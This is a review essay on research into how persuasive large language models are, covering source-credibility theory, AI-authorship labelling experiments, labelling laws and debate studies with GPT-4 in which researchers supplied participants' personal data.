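# How source credibility and audience traits affect the persuasiveness of large language models

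## Source, message and audience in persuasion research

Large language models (LLMs), such as the one behind ChatGPT, are computer programs that are trained on vast amounts of text and write replies to whatever a person types. Since about 2022, researchers have run experiments on how well they persuade people. Participants rate their agreement with a claim, read an argument the model wrote or chat with it for a few minutes, and then rate the claim again. In many of these studies, the second rating is closer to the position the model argued for. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared LLMs with human persuaders. The average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. But results varied between the studies, and sampling error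 explains only about a quarter of that variation.

An AI-written text can change someone's opinion for different reasons. Suppose a woman reads four paragraphs in favour of a carbon tax, labelled "written by an AI", and her support for the tax rises by ten points on a scale from 0 to 100. Perhaps the paragraphs gave good reasons. Perhaps she thinks machines are neutral, and the same paragraphs from a lobbyist would not have persuaded her. Or perhaps she had never thought about carbon taxes, and any competent paragraph would have persuaded her. Psychologists group such causes under source, message and audience, a division far older than LLMs. They call the person or model trying to change an opinion the persuader, and the person whose opinion they measure the persuadee. Attitude change is the shift in the persuadee's stated agreement.

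### Source credibility

Source credibility is the degree to which the person being persuaded sees the source as expert and trustworthy. A source can seem to have one quality but not the other. Most people would accept that a tobacco company's chemist knows about tobacco, but many would still discount what he says about it. Someone may similarly think that a chatbot is well informed but serves its maker's interests.

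In the classic test, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students a booklet of four articles on current issues and varied the source named at the end of each. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its source in some booklets and Pravda, the Soviet newspaper, in others. Before the experiment, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, while 1% had rated Pravda trustworthy.

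A net 23.0% of opinions moved towards the article's position (those that moved towards it minus those that moved away) when the article carried a trusted name, compared with 6.6% when it carried a distrusted one. Scores on a quiz about the facts in the articles were nearly equal, at 3.36 and 3.26 right answers out of 4, so the students had taken in the same material but differed in whether they accepted it. The gap in opinion change varied widely by topic. It was 36% against zero for the submarines, but on the future of cinemas a distrusted gossip columnist did slightly better than Fortune magazine. Only 61 students were present for all three questionnaires, which left about 25 to 36 readings per topic for each type of source, so the differences between topics may be noise.

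Four weeks later, the gap had almost closed because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Hovland and Weiss proposed that this "sleeper effect" occurs because people remember the content but stop associating it with the source that made them reject it. If they were right, a warning about a source may delay persuasion more than it prevents it.

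The experiment has two limitations that matter for research on AI. The students rated only the sources' trustworthiness, but Oppenheimer also knew more than Pravda about submarines, so the effects of trustworthiness and expertise can't be separated. Every article also had a named source, and Hovland and Weiss acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether trust had increased persuasion or distrust had reduced it. An experiment that compares "written by an AI" with "written by a person" has the same problem unless some participants see no label.

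*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of experiments and concluded that credible sources generally persuade more, but that high credibility can make a source less persuasive under certain conditions. The variables that change the effect, called moderators, fell into five classes: other features of the source, the message, the channel, the receiver, and the destination. A list of moderators is useful to advertisers, but it does not explain when the source should matter.

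### The elaboration likelihood model

The best-known account of that kind is the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo set out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). They developed it in response to conflicting findings. Expert sources had raised persuasion in some experiments, made no difference in others and lowered it in a few, and the results for nearly every other variable studied were similarly mixed.

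In persuasion research, "elaboration" means careful thinking about the reasons relevant to an issue. It depends on a person's motivation and ability. Motivation comes from factors such as personal relevance, responsibility for the outcome, and "need for cognition", a general liking for effortful thought. Ability comes from prior knowledge, a message the person can follow, and the absence of distraction.

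When people are both motivated and able to think about a message, they test its arguments against what they already know and produce favourable or unfavourable thoughts of their own. Producing objections while a message comes in is called counterarguing. If their thoughts are mostly favourable and they store them in memory, their attitude moves towards the message, but if the thoughts are mostly unfavourable, it can move away. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route, and argue that the resulting attitude change lasts longer, resists attack better and is a better predictor of behaviour.

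People who lack the motivation or ability to weigh the arguments settle on a position using cues, if there are any, such as an expert's name, a likeable speaker or the sheer number of arguments. This is the peripheral route, and the attitude changes it produces are relatively temporary. Without a cue, people keep the attitude they started with. Motivation alone is not enough. A man whose pension depends on a reform has every reason to judge it carefully, but if he cannot follow the actuarial argument, he will have to go by who is making it. The two routes are ends of a continuum, so the more people scrutinise the arguments, the less the cues should influence them, and vice versa.

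Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested that trade-off on 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recording in favour of a compulsory final examination for seniors. Half believed the exam might be introduced in the next year, and half believed it was ten years away and so would not affect them. Half were told that the proposal came from a commission led by a Princeton professor, and half that a high-school class had written it. Half heard strong arguments, with statistics on achievement scores at other universities, and the rest heard weak ones, such as a story about a friend who had taken the exam and now had a prestigious job.

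Students who expected to sit the examination responded mainly to the arguments. The source had more influence on those who did not, and only in that group was the expert significantly more persuasive than the high-school class. The model implies this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than its fame suggests because the interaction between relevance and expertise was only just statistically significant.

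In the same study, Petty and colleagues asked the students to rate how qualified the speaker was on an 11-point scale. Ratings were 1.1 points higher for the professor than for the high-school class, and 2.7 points higher for strong arguments than for weak ones. The students thus judged expertise more from the arguments than from the credentials. So when a survey after a chat shows that people who found the AI credible also changed their views more, the arguments may have made the AI seem credible, and credibility may not be a separate cause of the change.

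Chaiken (1980) had drawn a similar distinction a year earlier, between systematic processing, in which people work through the content, and heuristic processing, in which they apply simple decision rules. In one of her experiments, uninvolved participants were persuaded more by one argument from a likeable person than by five from an unlikeable one, while involved participants showed a slight tendency the other way. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) rejected the distinction and proposed a single route, in which people weigh a source's reputation as evidence, just as they weigh an argument. On their view, a careful reader may still reasonably care who wrote the text.

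The elaboration likelihood model is more flexible than its two routes to persuasion suggest. Petty and Cacioppo allow the same variable to serve as an argument, act as a cue, or change how much people think and in which direction. This flexibility makes the model realistic but also hard to refute, because without an independent measure of how hard people were thinking, a researcher can use it to explain almost any source effect afterwards.

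### What an AI label might do

An authorship label is a statement, true or false, that an AI or a person wrote a text. Existing ideas about how people react to machines lead to opposite predictions about its effect.

Communication researchers use the term "machine heuristic" for the rule of thumb that machines are accurate and impartial, so their output is probably right. A reader who applies it should be easier to persuade when a message is labelled as coming from an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe algorithm appreciation as trusting computers too much and algorithm aversion as trusting them less than would be rational. Appreciation would also make the reader easier to persuade, while aversion would have the opposite effect. They trace the two terms to work by Logg and colleagues (2019) and Dietvorst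 and colleagues (2015).

Aversion and appreciation describe results, and researchers can't use them to predict a new case without specifying the circumstances that lead to each. Jones and colleagues also note that the advice in this older research came mostly in narrow formats, such as a binary recommendation or a fixed explanation. It is unclear whether people would react the same way to an essay on immigration.

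In the elaboration likelihood model, an AI label could act as a simple cue for or against a text. It could also make readers suspicious and therefore more attentive, which should help a well-argued text and hurt a poor one. Or it could lead them to look specifically for faults, which would hurt both. An average effect near zero could therefore mean that the label affected different readers in ways that cancelled out, that it raised the author's apparent expertise but lowered its apparent trustworthiness, or that nobody noticed it.

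### What counts as a good argument

The obvious alternative to explaining an AI's persuasiveness by its source is that the AI argues better. How much this explains depends on what "better" means, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, quote the persuasion scholars O'Keefe and Jackson: "there is no clear general abstract characterization of what constitutes argument quality."

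Rescala and colleagues list three senses in which an argument can be good. It can be effective, meaning that it convinces people. It can be cogent, meaning that each premise is acceptable and together they lead to the conclusion. Or it can be reasonable, meaning that it helps to resolve the disagreement at hand. An argument can easily be good in one sense but not another. A proof that nobody can follow is cogent but convinces no one. A frightening anecdote about one patient may persuade many people without supporting the conclusion. A speaker may also argue cogently and convince the audience of a point that the other side never disputed, which does not help to resolve the disagreement.

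Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024), in *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, divide argument quality into logical, rhetorical and dialectical dimensions, with fifteen finer notions beneath them. They treat the subjectivity of quality judgments as a separate difficulty. Their example is an argument that the racial slur in *Huckleberry Finn* should not be censored because Twain captured the everyday English of the Midwest. The claim is relevant, but its effectiveness may depend on the reader's background, and a highly literate reader may want a clearer logical link. Data that Rescala and colleagues took from a former debating website indicate how much such judgments vary. Visitors voted on which side of a debate made the more convincing arguments, or declared a tie. A single voter agreed with the rest of the voters 61% of the time, well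 above the 33% expected from blind guessing but far from full agreement.

Effectiveness is the easiest of the three to measure but the most likely to mislead. Suppose an AI's essays change people's views more than human essays do, and a researcher concludes that the AI's arguments were better. If "better" means "more effective", the researcher has restated the finding without explaining it.

In 1981, Petty and colleagues picked their strong arguments from a pool that had drawn mainly favourable thoughts in a pretest, and their weak ones from a pool that had drawn mainly counterarguments. This was legitimate for their purpose, because they wanted to know when a difference in strength matters and needed only to be sure that there was one. But the procedure cannot show what makes an argument strong, and a later author who cites the study as proof that good arguments persuade is reasoning in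 a circle.

To avoid circularity, researchers can measure argument quality independently of the attitude change it is supposed to explain. Judges who know neither the author nor the outcome can rate whether the premises hold up and support the conclusion. Researchers can also count something definite, such as checkable facts, and test whether the count predicts attitude change. Asking judges how convincing they find the text does not solve the problem, because it again defines quality by persuasiveness.

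### Measuring attitude change

Studies usually measure persuasion by asking participants to rate their views before and after reading a message, often on a scale from 0 to 100. In a typical example, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants rated their support for a policy, read one persuasive message about it under an AI label, a human label or no label, and rated their support again. The analysis compared the later ratings across labels while holding the earlier ones constant, in effect comparing people with the same initial support. The study used policies on which people had weak prior views, to maximize the chance of detecting any difference between the labels.

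Researchers use a control group because a change in people's answers after they read a message may not be caused by the message. People answer the same question differently on a second try, and some drift towards what they think the experimenter wants. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment on propaganda by Goldstein and colleagues. Among people who read an article by GPT-3, an early LLM, 43.5% agreed with its thesis, compared with 24.4% of those who read no article. The article's effect is the difference of 19 points, so the 43.5% alone would have been misleading.

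Chat studies use a control conversation, in which the participant talks with the model for about as long on an unrelated subject. Comparing against this conversation removes the effects of answering a second questionnaire or having a pleasant chat. It does not remove the effects of noticing a persuasion attempt, which may make people go along with it or resist, because the control conversation contains no such attempt. To make their attempt harder to notice, Hovland and Weiss (1951) presented their first questionnaire as a national opinion survey and distributed the articles five days later as part of a guest lecture.

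Many studies measure perceived persuasiveness, by asking people how convincing a message is, instead of attitude change. This takes only one question and no baseline, but it is a poor substitute, because someone who already supports a carbon tax can find an essay in its favour convincing without changing their view. Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings may overstate persuasion, because people's answers reflect how they want to appear or how they imagine they would react. Their meta-analysis used these ratings only where a study had no measure closer to a change in belief or behaviour. Noels and colleagues report a case in which the measures diverged. When Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages to suit readers' personalities, the effects on what people would pay or donate were smaller and less consistent than the effects on how persuasive they found the messages.

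Research on sources faces a further difficulty because a source label can directly affect how readers rate a text. Hovland and Weiss asked their students whether the facts in each article justified its conclusion. Among students who had agreed with the position from the start, 72% said yes when the article carried a trusted name and 51% when the same article carried a distrusted one. An AI label could likewise lower a text's ratings without changing the text's effect on readers' opinions of the carbon tax.

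### Crossing the true author with the stated author

To separate the text from the belief about who wrote it, researchers have to vary both independently. Some readers get the AI's text and some a person's, and within each group some see a label that reads "AI" and some a label that reads "human". Half of the labels are therefore false. Take invented results, in points of attitude change:

| | Labelled "AI" | Labelled "human" |
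|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the text | 9 | 10 |
| A person wrote the text | 5 | 7 |

The effect of the text is the difference between the rows. The AI's text scores 4 points higher than the person's under the AI label (9 − 5) and 3 points higher under the human label (10 − 7), an average of 3.5. The effect of the label is the difference between the columns. Changing the label from AI to human adds 1 point to the AI's text (10 − 9) and 2 points to the person's (7 − 5), an average of 1.5.

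Now suppose a researcher labels every message truthfully, as ethics boards would recommend. She sees only the 9 and the 7, and reports that the AI is 2 points more persuasive. That difference is the text effect minus the label effect, 3.5 − 1.5. It would also be 2 points if the AI's text added 2 points and its label had no effect, or if the text added 8 and the label subtracted 6. Hiding the label would change nothing if the label had no effect, but would make the AI far more persuasive if the label subtracted 6 points.

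An experiment that uses only an AI-written text cannot show whether a label would affect a human-written text differently. A researcher might find that labeling the text as AI-written makes it 1 point less persuasive, but miss that the same label would make a human-written text 2 points less persuasive. Leaving off the labels does not isolate the effect of the text either, because readers will guess who wrote it, and some will guess correctly.

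Some experiments of this kind are outside persuasion research. In one, *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 556 people chose which of two passages better matched a literary style. GPT-4 wrote one passage, and the other came from a translation of the French writer Raymond Queneau. Some participants saw the correct authorship labels, some saw them reversed and some saw none. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) independently varied the true and the stated author of relationship advice. In its second experiment, the label appeared on every page with a matching icon, and participants had to recall their instructions twice. Such precautions matter because a label can only affect people who have seen it and believe it. A question that tests whether participants saw and believed the label is called a manipulation check. Without one, a finding of no label effect may mean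 only that participants skimmed the page.

The table does not show how effects differ between readers. An average shift of 9 points can mean that everyone moved 9 points, or that one person in five moved 45 and the rest did not move. Researchers can randomly assign texts, labels and sometimes a reader's circumstances, as Petty and colleagues did when they set the examination either one or ten years away. But they cannot assign traits such as enjoyment of thinking, level of education or political history. If people with little prior knowledge shift more, the cause may therefore be their lack of knowledge or anything that tends to accompany it.

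## Experiments that label the same text as written by AI or by a person

Researchers can test whether people resist a message because an AI wrote it by keeping the wording fixed and changing only the named author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues did this with policy opinions and found no significant effect of the label (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, PNAS Nexus, 2026). Several other teams, working mostly on health and science, have found that an AI label makes a text seem less credible or less convincing.

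### An experiment on policy opinions

Gallegos and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o model write four messages of about 100 words each. One argued that geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) is too risky, one that importing drugs endangers safety controls, one that college athletes should receive salaries, and one that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. They prompted the model to include two expert sources of data and an expert quotation in each message, and corrected factual errors by hand.

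In July 2024, 1,601 Americans on Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, each read one message. About a third were told it came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", a third were told it came from "a policy expert trained in U.S. policy", and the rest were told nothing about the author. Participants in the labelled groups first had to pick one of ten numbered AI models or experts, which made the label hard to overlook. All measures used a scale from 0 to 100.

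| | AI label | Human label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in support for the policy | 9.4 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Rise in confidence | 8.0 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| Rated accuracy of the message | 63.5 | 64.8 | 63.9 |
| Willingness to share it | 43.9 | 45.7 | 45.6 |

Support rose by 9.74 points on average. After adjusting for the policy and people's initial support, Gallegos and colleagues estimated that the AI label produced 1.04 points less attitude change than the human label. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. Compared with no label, the AI label produced 0.11 points more attitude change (interval from 1.73 less to 1.96 more). Rated accuracy was 1.19 points lower with the AI label than with the human label (interval from 3.50 lower to 1.13 higher), and willingness to share was 1.66 points lower (5.49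 lower to 2.18 higher). None of these differences is statistically significant.

The paper's title is slightly stronger than its data justify. At the unfavourable ends of the intervals, the AI label would reduce the message's persuasive effect by about a quarter compared with the human label, and by less than a fifth compared with no label.

Gallegos and colleagues report that 94.6% of the AI-label group and 89.3% of the human-label group believed the label, or 92.0% overall. Their manipulation check was lenient: according to the preprint's appendix, participants who guessed the wrong author still passed if they said they hadn't wondered about authorship until they saw the survey question. The 29 and 57 people who failed make up 5.4% and 10.7% of groups of about 534, so the published percentages appear to be pass rates under this rule. Some of the 92% may have had no particular belief about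 the author.

When the researchers dropped the people who failed, the gap between the AI and human labels widened to 1.82 points, just short of significance (p = 0.063). This could mean that the label has a small effect on people who believe it. But dropping people because of how they reacted to a label undoes the random assignment. The researchers dropped twice as many doubters from the human-label group as from the AI-label group, and if doubters were harder to persuade, this alone would have raised the human-label group's average.

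The team also checked whether party, education, age, prior knowledge of the topic or experience with AI tools changed the label's effect. Only age had a subgroup result that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Among participants above the median age, the AI label produced 3.13 points less attitude change than the human label (interval −5.80 to −0.46). Among younger participants, it produced 1.14 points more, but this difference was not significant.

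The evidence that the label's effect varies with age is weak. The direct test gave p = 0.073, and older participants showed no significant difference in persuasion between the AI label and no label. The average participant was 40, so "older" here includes many people in their forties. Democrats were estimated to be less persuaded under the AI label than under the human label, and Republicans more persuaded, but neither estimate was statistically significant after the correction.

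### Studies in which an AI label lowered ratings

An early and much-cited study by Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared vaccination messages by GPT-3 with official ones from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. According to Noels and colleagues, GPT-3 could produce highly effective messages, but participants liked them less when they were labelled as written by AI than when they were attributed to a human authority such as the CDC. This finding concerns how participants judged the messages, not how much the messages persuaded them. The comparison was also between an unfamiliar machine and a national agency, so part of the gap may reflect the agency's standing.

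*Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels* (Teigen, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) found very large differences between source labels. In the experiment, 199 people in the UK read dialogues in which one character passes on an argument for something invented, such as a stomach drug called Celunova. GPT-4 had written every argument, but the label attributed it to an AI, an AI trained on data from the field, an average UK citizen, or a professional (a doctor, a financial analyst or a political analyst). Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the other character was to follow the advice.

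| Label | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 76.8 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Average citizen | 71.2 | 62.7 | 66.5 |
| AI trained on the field's data | 57.3 | 55.0 | 61.7 |
| AI | 55.8 | 49.8 | 54.6 |

The professional scored significantly higher than the trained AI in all three fields, and in health even the average citizen did. Describing the AI as specially trained did not significantly raise its score, but the doctor did not score significantly higher than the citizen either. With only about 50 people per label, the experiment could detect only large differences.

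The scores that Teigen and colleagues call persuasiveness are participants' predictions of whether a fictional man would take a fictional drug. The task gave participants no opportunity to change their own opinions. People who don't object to AI advice may still expect others to, so the scores could partly measure beliefs about public distrust of AI.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues asked participants about both the text and its sender. In December 2024, they showed 1,500 American adults four real posts from the CDC's Instagram account, on topics such as antibiotics and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all four. Some participants saw a badge and caption stating that AI had generated or edited the post, some saw a denial that AI was involved, and some saw neither. A fifth group was told only after the last post that, according to news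 reports, the CDC had been using AI for such messages and had decided not to disclose it.

Disclosure before reading lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, where the average was 6.12. Posts labeled "edited by AI" were no more credible than those labeled "generated by AI". Trust in the CDC was 0.50 points lower after late disclosure than after early disclosure. The late-disclosure group had also just learned of a cover-up, so the drop cannot be attributed to AI authorship alone.

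The paper reports in its results section that disclosure lowered trust in the CDC by 0.18 points, but its discussion says that early disclosure had no effect. Both statements can be true if 0.18 is an average over early and late disclosure. If trust fell by 0.50 points in the late group alone, which was about a third of the participants who learned of AI use, the average drop would be 0.17 points.

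Long and colleagues also claim that people who saw an early disclosure retained 17% less information. They seem to have misread their statistical model, where a coefficient of −0.19 means 17% lower odds of a correct answer. Participants answered 79% of the quiz questions correctly on average, and reducing the odds by 17% lowers that score by about three percentage points. The researchers measured credibility, learning and clicks on a link for more information (which disclosure did not affect), but they did not ask whether participants' views on antibiotics had changed.

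In *The Effects of Assumed AI vs. Human Authorship*, Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle had 734 participants rate a science article written by GPT. Labelling the article as written by AI rather than by a person lowered the message's rated credibility by 0.36 standard deviations and the source's by 0.24.

### Whether the choice of measure explains the conflict

The results above seem to fit together if AI labels lower people's judgements of a text without changing its effect on their opinions. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people's ratings of political messages do not necessarily match how persuasive the messages are. The title of a paper by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, also fits this explanation, because the rest of the title describes the broader effects as limited.

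But the policy experiment measured both attitude change and rated accuracy, and the AI label lowered each by only about 0.06 standard deviations relative to the human label (converted using the published standard errors). If labels affected people's judgements much more than their opinions, the accuracy ratings should have fallen further.

Other studies of ratings also found little or no penalty for the AI label. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 people read one of two very short stories labelled as AI-written, human-written or neither. The labels had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, or on whether people would recommend the story. In the first experiment of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, participants rated AI-written relationship advice above human-written advice regardless of the label.

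A meta-analysis by Huang and Wang is less direct evidence on the same point, because it included formats as different as newscasts and live chats rather than testing labels on fixed text. As summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, it covered 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators did equally well on perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, and AI did worse only on stated intentions. On the tidy account, AI should have done worse on perceptions as well.

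*Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the claims that the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This is unsurprising, because a picture is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded the event. An argument for paying college athletes does not depend on its author in that way, although its statistics might.

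The choice of measure therefore explains some of the conflict, most clearly for Teigen and colleagues, who asked participants to guess someone else's reaction. The other studies found small effects or none. Early disclosure lowered the credibility of the CDC posts by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the policy experiment's interval for accuracy extends to a drop of 0.18. Differences in subject and text could explain a gap of this size. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that their messages stayed persuasive under the label because they relied on facts and credible sources, which tend to persuade regardless of who presents them. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a similar finding by Ji and Zhang, in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive but strong arguments partly made up for it.

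A better test would put a prominent label on strong and weak versions of the same health message and ask readers what they think of the message and what they now believe.

### Labels that readers miss

Participants in the policy experiment had to interact with the label, but outside a laboratory a label is more likely to be a line of small print. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that in Germany, in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*. Participants read one of three short ChatGPT texts about nutrition. About half also saw a sentence directly below the text saying that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. The researchers analysed 774 people, excluding 54 others who had said their answers should not count.

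The note had no significant effect on any of five ratings: trustworthiness, interest, comprehensibility, intention to follow the advice, and willingness to share it. Trustworthiness came closest to significance, at 5.21 with the note and 5.38 without it on a seven-point scale (p = 0.061). This difference became significant when the 54 excluded people were included (p = 0.030), so the null result for trust depends on leaving them out. The study did not measure whether the texts changed anyone's beliefs about nutrition.

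However, only 41.5% of the readers shown the note (159 of 383) said that the text had named a source, and only 35% (135 of 383) could say that the source was ChatGPT or an AI. The question came after the ratings and after a task in which participants summarised the text in a message to a friend, so some may have noticed the note and then forgotten it.

A label's average effect shrinks when readers miss it. If the label does nothing to those readers, the average equals the effect on people who notice it multiplied by the share who notice. In the nutrition study, trustworthiness fell by an average of 0.14 standard deviations. If only the 35% who identified the AI had noticed the note, the drop among them would be about 0.4, similar to the effect on the credibility of the science article. Using the largest drop within the confidence interval, it would be 0.8. A "no effect" finding with so few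 aware readers is therefore compatible with a substantial penalty among those who know that an AI wrote the text.

König and colleagues compared readers who noticed the note with readers who did not. Those who noticed it were less willing to share the text (3.34 against 3.83), but trust did not differ significantly. The study did not assign people to notice the note, and readers with more education and better knowledge of nutrition, who may share less anyway, were more likely to identify the AI. Readers who overlooked the note were also more willing to share than readers who were given no note (3.61). A note that people have not seen cannot have made them more willing to share, so at least part of the gap probably comes from the kind of people who miss notes.

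Dilution does not explain every null result. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chatted with a persuasive chatbot. Some were first told that it was an AI and shown the EU's label for AI-generated content, and 97.8% of those who saw the label recalled it. Support for the policy under discussion rose by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a bound fixed in advance, ruled out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. This is better evidence of no meaningful effect than a non-significant difference, though people in the control group may well have assumed that the chatbot was an AI.

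### Preference for human authorship

A text may do better under a human label than under an AI label because people rate human work more highly, rather than because they mark AI work down. Zhang and Gosline reported this effect, which they call "human favoritism", for advertising, in work that Noels and colleagues summarise. Participants judged ads by GPT-4 to be better than ads by human experts. When they learned who had made each ad, their ratings of the human ads rose, which narrowed the AI's lead but did not reverse it.

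The policy experiment included an unlabelled group, which is needed to separate the two explanations. Support rose by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label, and by slightly more with the human label. Human favouritism would produce this pattern, but the human label's advantage over no label was only 1.16 points and was not significant. For the CDC posts, by contrast, disclosing AI use lowered credibility relative to no label, while explicitly denying AI use did not significantly raise it.

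These patterns need not conflict, because readers who see no label still have beliefs about who wrote the text. Long and colleagues report that their participants did not suspect AI when nobody mentioned it. If readers already assume that a person wrote a text, they learn nothing new from a human label, so any preference for human work will look like a penalty for AI. In the policy experiment, 39% of the unlabelled group thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. As more readers assume that unlabelled text is AI-written, the same preference could increasingly look like a bonus for text labelled as human.

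According to Noels and colleagues, Schneiders and colleagues found that people were more willing to act on an LLM's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know the source. The AI's advantage disappeared when they knew the source. Knowing the source could have lowered their trust in the AI, raised their trust in the lawyer, or both.

### What labelling laws can achieve

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets out its transparency duties. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief by the team that ran the policy experiment, says the Act requires those who deploy AI-generated or manipulated content to label it. Two American bills introduced in 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, would have created similar rules, but Congress passed neither.

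Under such rules AI text carries a label and human text usually carries none, so a law's effect depends on the difference between an AI label and no label. That difference was 0.11 points in the policy experiment and 0.06 in the chatbot experiment. The AI label fell further short of a human expert label, but that comparison is less relevant because few laws would require people to certify their own work. This evidence suggests that labels would do very little to protect voters from persuasive AI text, although Gallegos and colleagues add that even small effects could matter across a large population.

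Labels can still help readers who want to know what they are reading, but only if readers see them. The nutrition study is more discouraging on this point than the policy experiment, because a plainly worded sentence under the text failed to inform most of the people it was meant for. The information also gets lost when people pass a text on. When participants in the nutrition study summarised what they had read for a friend, only 17 of 569 mentioned AI, although about half of them had never seen the note.

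The wording of a label matters as well as its prominence. According to Long and colleagues, Altay and Gilardi found that people trusted headlines labeled as AI-generated less because most assumed that the AI had done everything. The penalty disappeared when the researchers explained that the AI's role had been limited, for example to improving clarity. In the CDC experiment, replacing "generated" with "edited" did not remove the penalty, so a short label may mislead readers about texts that people and machines wrote together.

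Disclosing that a chatbot is meant to persuade may reduce persuasion more than disclosing that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* is subtitled "Disclosing Persuasive Intent Reduces Persuasion". People have more reason to be on guard when they know that someone set up a chatbot to change their minds than when they know only that it is an AI, which gives them little basis for deciding whether to believe it.

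## What people believe about their opponent in debates and chats

In the experiments with fixed texts, participants could only read. In a debate or chat they can also reply, and they may reply differently to a machine than to a person. Their belief about who is on the other side could therefore affect how far they are persuaded by changing both how much they trust the other side's words and what they write in reply.

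### Debates against GPT-4 or a person

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate online against either GPT-4 or another participant. The topics were 30 propositions about American society and politics, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants first rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and the platform then randomly assigned them a side to argue. They had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. They weren't told whether their opponent was a human or an AI. Afterwards they rated the proposition again and guessed which one they had debated.

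In half the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these details to make its arguments more convincing. They limited it to one or two sentences per stage, so it did not win by writing more.

Salvi and colleagues report their results as odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. Here the event is a participant finishing the debate above a given point on a scale of agreement with the opponent. The baseline is a human opponent with no personal data about the participant.

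| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. The article's abstract reports it as a percentage, saying that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. This figure is converted from the odds ratio (1.812 ÷ 2.812). It excludes cases where the two were equally persuasive, and it is not the share of opponents that GPT-4 persuaded.

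The shifts were small in absolute terms. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version with 820 participants, reported that people who debated a human moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent, while those who debated GPT-4 with personal data moved 0.14 points towards it. More than half of the 0.36-point gap comes from people moving away from human opponents. The researchers suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves, because they had to write their own arguments before reading their opponent's.

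The human opponents were ordinary survey participants who had a few minutes to argue for a side they might not believe in. The preprint found no sign that people argued less persuasively for positions they disagreed with (p = 0.18), but the experiment still compares GPT-4 with amateurs who had little time.

### Whether personal data helped GPT-4

The article became well known as evidence that AI can use a few facts about someone to persuade them. It originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it (P = 0.04). In September 2026 the journal published *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) because the team had made a calculation error. The correct estimate is 48.7% higher odds, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (P = 0.07).

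The experiment therefore does not establish whether the personal data helped, and the interval is wide enough to include a doubling of the odds. GPT-4 with personal data did beat humans without it, but that result combines any effect of the data with any advantage GPT-4 already had. The corrected article still claims that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did. Neither GPT-4's improvement with the data nor the humans' decline is statistically significant, so the claim needs a direct test of the difference between the two changes.

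The team also found no clear difference in style between the arguments GPT-4 wrote with personal data and those it wrote without. GPT-4 could still have chosen different arguments when it had the data.

### Guesses about the opponent

Participants who debated GPT-4 identified it as an AI about three-quarters of the time. Those who debated a person were right 52.0% of the time, no better than chance, so almost half of them mistook their opponent for an AI.

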